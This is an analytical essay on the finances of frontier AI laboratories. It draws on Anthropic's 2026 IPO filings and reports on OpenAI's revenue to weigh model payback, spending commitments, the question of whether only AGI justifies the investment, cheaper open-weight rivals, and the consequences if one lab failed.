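Both laboratories make money on every model, but the second still needs outside capital for each new one, three times as much as for the last. If it kept its development costs flat, it would double its money on each model and wouldn't need investors. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described his company similarly, saying that each model is profitable and its earnings go into a much larger one.

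The laboratory with the higher payback is still vulnerable to rivals. If its models would otherwise earn the same amount every month for a year, and rivals begin to overtake them after only six months, its payback falls from 4 to 2.

### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic published its accounts in October and November 2026, before it sold shares. The table combines figures from Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) and Sacra. The first-quarter figures are calculated from totals for longer periods.

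| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Share of revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | 72% | −$1.7 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 48% | +$1.0 billion |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 58% | −$0.6 billion |

Anthropic spends far less on running Claude for customers than on developing new models. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that running Claude for customers cost $2.4 billion in the first half of the year, against revenue of $16.3 billion. After also paying for marketing and the fees that partners such as Amazon charge for selling Claude, Anthropic kept 66 cents of each dollar, or about $10.8 billion. A sensitivity test in OnlyCFO's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) implies that research and development cost about $9.7 billion. So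 the models on sale earned slightly more than Anthropic was spending on their successors, but other overheads turned that into a small operating loss.

A year earlier, research and development had cost about a fifth as much, $1.9 billion. If that money paid for the models on sale in early 2026, their payback was about 5.5 and the cost multiple was 5. The one-year lag is a guess and this calculation ignores overheads, but it puts Anthropic very close to the threshold for not needing investors.

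Anthropic's net loss for the nine months to September was $104 billion, but about $94 billion of that was an accounting charge, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Anthropic had issued convertible notes, which are loans that lenders can exchange for shares, and accounting rules required it to record a loss when those shares became more valuable. Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* points out that Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June and still held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments, so most of the investors' money has so far been kept for future bills.

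In the third quarter, Anthropic's compute costs rose by 77% while its revenue rose by 47%. Sacra reports that Anthropic blamed $5 billion of short-term compute rented at higher prices. Anthropic orders most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, but 79% of its revenue depends on how much customers use Claude. OnlyCFO warns that customers can cut their spending much faster than Anthropic can cut its obligations.

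Anthropic also couldn't stop research and live off its existing models. Models released in the previous six months produced over 80% of its third-quarter revenue, so sales would probably fall soon after it stopped replacing them. If every laboratory lost its investors at once, though, each model would stay competitive for longer. At its third-quarter revenue and first-half margin, Anthropic would have about $45 billion a year for research and overheads without outside capital, more than the whole Manhattan Project cost in today's money. Losing investors would slow the work a great deal but wouldn't end it while customers kept paying.

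### OpenAI's flat autumn

OpenAI is further from covering its costs. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) puts OpenAI's annualized revenue at $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal outlook. According to Infobae's *OpenAI esperaba llegar a 70.000 millones de dólares* (2026), OpenAI had told investors in early October to expect at least $70 billion by the end of the year. Its compute bill for 2026 is also about $50 billion. Since annualized revenue reached that level only around September, compute alone will cost more than OpenAI earns this year.

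Media reports in September had already put OpenAI's revenue at about $70 billion. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said that this higher figure included partners' sales in full, to make it comparable with Anthropic's. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026) adds that investors had applied a growth rate of 70% to a starting figure of $40 billion. Anthropic's annualized revenue was $65 billion at the end of July, so the two companies may have been about level in September if their sales are counted the same way.

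Hindustan Times attributes much of OpenAI's stall to a weak reception for GPT-6.2. OpenAI's sales jumped after GPT-6 came out in September. Anthropic's growth slowed in the same quarter, which Zvi blames on disappointing Claude models and strong competition from OpenAI. If customers are switching back and forth between the two companies, total demand may still be growing quickly. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raises the worse possibility that demand for Anthropic's products is nearing saturation. Two months of one company's sales aren't enough to tell which is right, but a weak fourth quarter at Anthropic as well would make saturation much more likely.

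### What the two companies have promised to spend

Accounts of Anthropic's spending commitments range from $518 billion to over $900 billion. New deals and different counting rules explain most of the gap. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* reports the lower figure from a confidential draft of the company's prospectus. The next column uses the deals that Tom's Hardware found in the public version of 26 October.

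| Supplier | Confidential draft | Public prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leases) | $161.2 billion | $161.2 billion |
| Google | $111.1 billion | $114.5 billion |
| Amazon | $110 billion | $110 billion |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | $84.5 billion | $120.5 billion |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | $44.9 billion |
| AMD | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Nscale and Lambda | Not counted | $85.9 billion |
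| Google and others, delivered 2028–2031 | Not counted | $125–150 billion |
| Total | $518 billion | $782–807 billion |

That public version left Anthropic's own total blank. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November, included one, which Financial Express gives as $895.4 billion. Eight days later the total was $900.9 billion. The named deals end by 2036 and the total runs to 2045, so long data-centre leases probably explain part of the remaining difference.

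These totals fall due over several years, and Anthropic may not have to pay all of them. It can leave the SpaceXAI deal on 90 days' notice from early 2027. *The Fantastical Promises of a $2 Trillion IPO* (econjared, 2026) counts $516 billion as broadly non-cancelable. According to Cabot Wealth's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026), about $71 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, and nearly $450 billion by the end of 2030.

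To meet those payments, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and bank credit at the end of September. Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026) reports that the sale of shares would bring in another $104.8 billion after fees. Together, these sums are more than half of what it owes by 2030. But $26 billion of the new money came from seven technology companies, including Google, Nvidia and Broadcom, and several of them sell Anthropic chips or computing, so they are partly financing their own sales.

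OpenAI has promised about $750 billion by the end of the decade and had just over $130 billion on its balance sheet in September. If each company paid for its commitments entirely from revenue and spent 58% of revenue on compute, as Anthropic did in the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue would have to grow by about 45% a year until 2030 and OpenAI's by about 90%. These figures start from each company's latest annualized revenue. Anthropic recently grew that much in a single quarter, and OpenAI grew faster than 90% a year until this autumn. Cash reserves would lower both requirements, but further orders would raise them, and both companies plan to keep ordering.

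### Whether only AGI would justify the investment

In 2025 the investor David Cahn argued that ordinary AI sales could no longer justify the planned data centres, and that only AGI could. *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina* cites proposals for 100 or even 250 gigawatts of capacity, at a time when ChatGPT was earning $12 billion a year and Anthropic $5 billion. Companies were spending as though AGI had become more likely, while leading researchers were pushing back their predictions of when it would arrive.

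He also suspected that the boom was making AGI less likely over the next ten to twenty years, because companies were hiring students away from doctoral programmes and putting almost everything into larger language models. If AGI required a scientific discovery, fewer people would be looking for it, and the funding problem would be too much money in the wrong place rather than too little.

Wiblin is more hopeful about revenue. He thinks the roughly $600 billion invested in 2026 has to bring in about $600 billion a year, and that the industry might manage this without superintelligence if present trends last another couple of years. He was too optimistic about the first few months, because in July he thought OpenAI and Anthropic were on course for a combined $200 billion of annualized revenue by the end of 2026. With OpenAI at $50 billion, Anthropic would need $150 billion, more than twice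 its third-quarter rate.

Even so, the two companies now earn about $118 billion a year at their latest rates, seven times the $17 billion that Cahn counted. If the total tripled every year, it would reach $600 billion in 18 months. Doubling every year would get it there in a little over two years, and 50% annual growth in four. Other companies' AI sales would help, but the target is also rising, since the hyperscalers expect to invest about $1 trillion in 2027.

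One of Cahn's readers objected that AI could be worth trillions without reaching human level. If AI cut the world's wage bill by 1% and raised world output by 3%, the gain would be about $3.9 trillion a year, but most of that would go to customers. If AI companies collected a quarter of it (an invented share), they would earn about $1 trillion a year. That would cover the investment of 2026, but not the trillions a year needed for the full build-out to 2032.

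Cahn's evidence that progress had slowed has not held up, but he is still probably right about the largest plans. Wiblin's case is stronger for the investment already made. Share prices imply an outcome between the two. By econjared's method, Anthropic would have to earn $519 billion a year within five years to justify a $2 trillion valuation, and about $390 billion to justify its actual price at listing. PitchBook (2026) estimated that even the $965 billion valuation in May implied revenue of $345–450 billion in 2030. Anthropic values the world's knowledge work at more than $40 trillion a year, so $390 billion is only about 1% of its intended market. Shareholders can do well if AI becomes a very successful tool.

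### Cheaper rivals

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could spoil that outcome by shortening the time a leading model has to earn its margin. Some investors were already asking about cheap open competitors on the day Anthropic listed, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*.

OpenAI and Anthropic still receive 86% of what companies spend on connecting their software to language models, according to an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures cited in Observer. Menlo owns shares in Anthropic. Spending also understates the use of cheap models, because a company that moves its work to a model costing a tenth as much spends 90% less for the same amount of use.

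Some competitors also use distillation to catch up with the leaders. They train their models on a better model's answers, which costs far less than developing the same abilities independently. Anthropic disclosed that 5–7% of its revenue in 2026 came from customers who broke its rules, and OnlyCFO thinks most of them were distilling Claude. At 6%, the customers who broke the rules paid Anthropic about $2 billion in nine months.

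This is how the funding argument could be right even if AI remained extremely useful. Customers and imitators would get nearly all the benefit, and no laboratory would collect enough to pay for the next stage. The imitators could not easily take over, because they would have less to copy once the leaders cut their research. Google would be better placed than OpenAI or Anthropic, since it can pay for models with advertising revenue and use them in its own products.

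### If one laboratory fails

*Finance and AI Timelines*, a 2025 essay, predicted that investors would force AI companies to concentrate on profits within 12 to 18 months, which would slow progress towards AGI. The prediction was wrong about Anthropic, whose investors have just given it more money than ever. It fits OpenAI a little better. OpenAI has started selling advertising, which brings in $3 billion a year, and it recently reduced both the size of a funding round and the valuation it was asking for. One of the essay's readers thought that if money became scarce, richer companies would absorb the independent laboratories, with Microsoft taking OpenAI and Amazon taking Anthropic.

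The staff could move quickly. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Microsoft offered jobs to everyone at the company, and within days more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to accept. The models are files, so a buyer could run them on its own chips and keep selling them. It would need to hurry, because most of a laboratory's revenue comes from models less than six months old. The laboratory's methods would last longer, in documents and in the memories of the people who moved.

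Most of the chips would go back to their owners or lenders, who would look for new customers to rent them. If OpenAI has about half of the two companies' combined share, it has about a tenth of the world's compute. If supply keeps tripling each year, growth adds that much in about a month. Rivals short of compute could use the freed chips.

Anthropic relies heavily on TPUs, which would be harder to place with other customers than Nvidia's chips because fewer companies know how to use them. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026) describes a $63 billion deal in which banks and the investment firm Blackstone finance TPU equipment for Anthropic to lease. If Anthropic stops paying and the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of the debt, Broadcom pays the difference. On a debt of $40 billion, for example, the guarantee would cover $29 billion. If the equipment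 sold for $15 billion, Broadcom would pay $14 billion and the lenders would lose $11 billion. Broadcom could owe up to about $43 billion under this deal.

How much a failure slowed the field would depend on its cause. If OpenAI failed because Anthropic and Google had taken its customers, they would take over its market and could hire its researchers, much as Waymo carried on after Uber and GM gave up. If it failed because customers wanted less AI, the survivors would be losing revenue too, while their lenders took losses on OpenAI's data centres. Investors already treat OpenAI's fortunes as linked to those of other companies. When news came out in December that OpenAI's revenue was flat, shares in SoftBank, one of its largest backers, fell 7% in Tokyo, and Nvidia's also fell.
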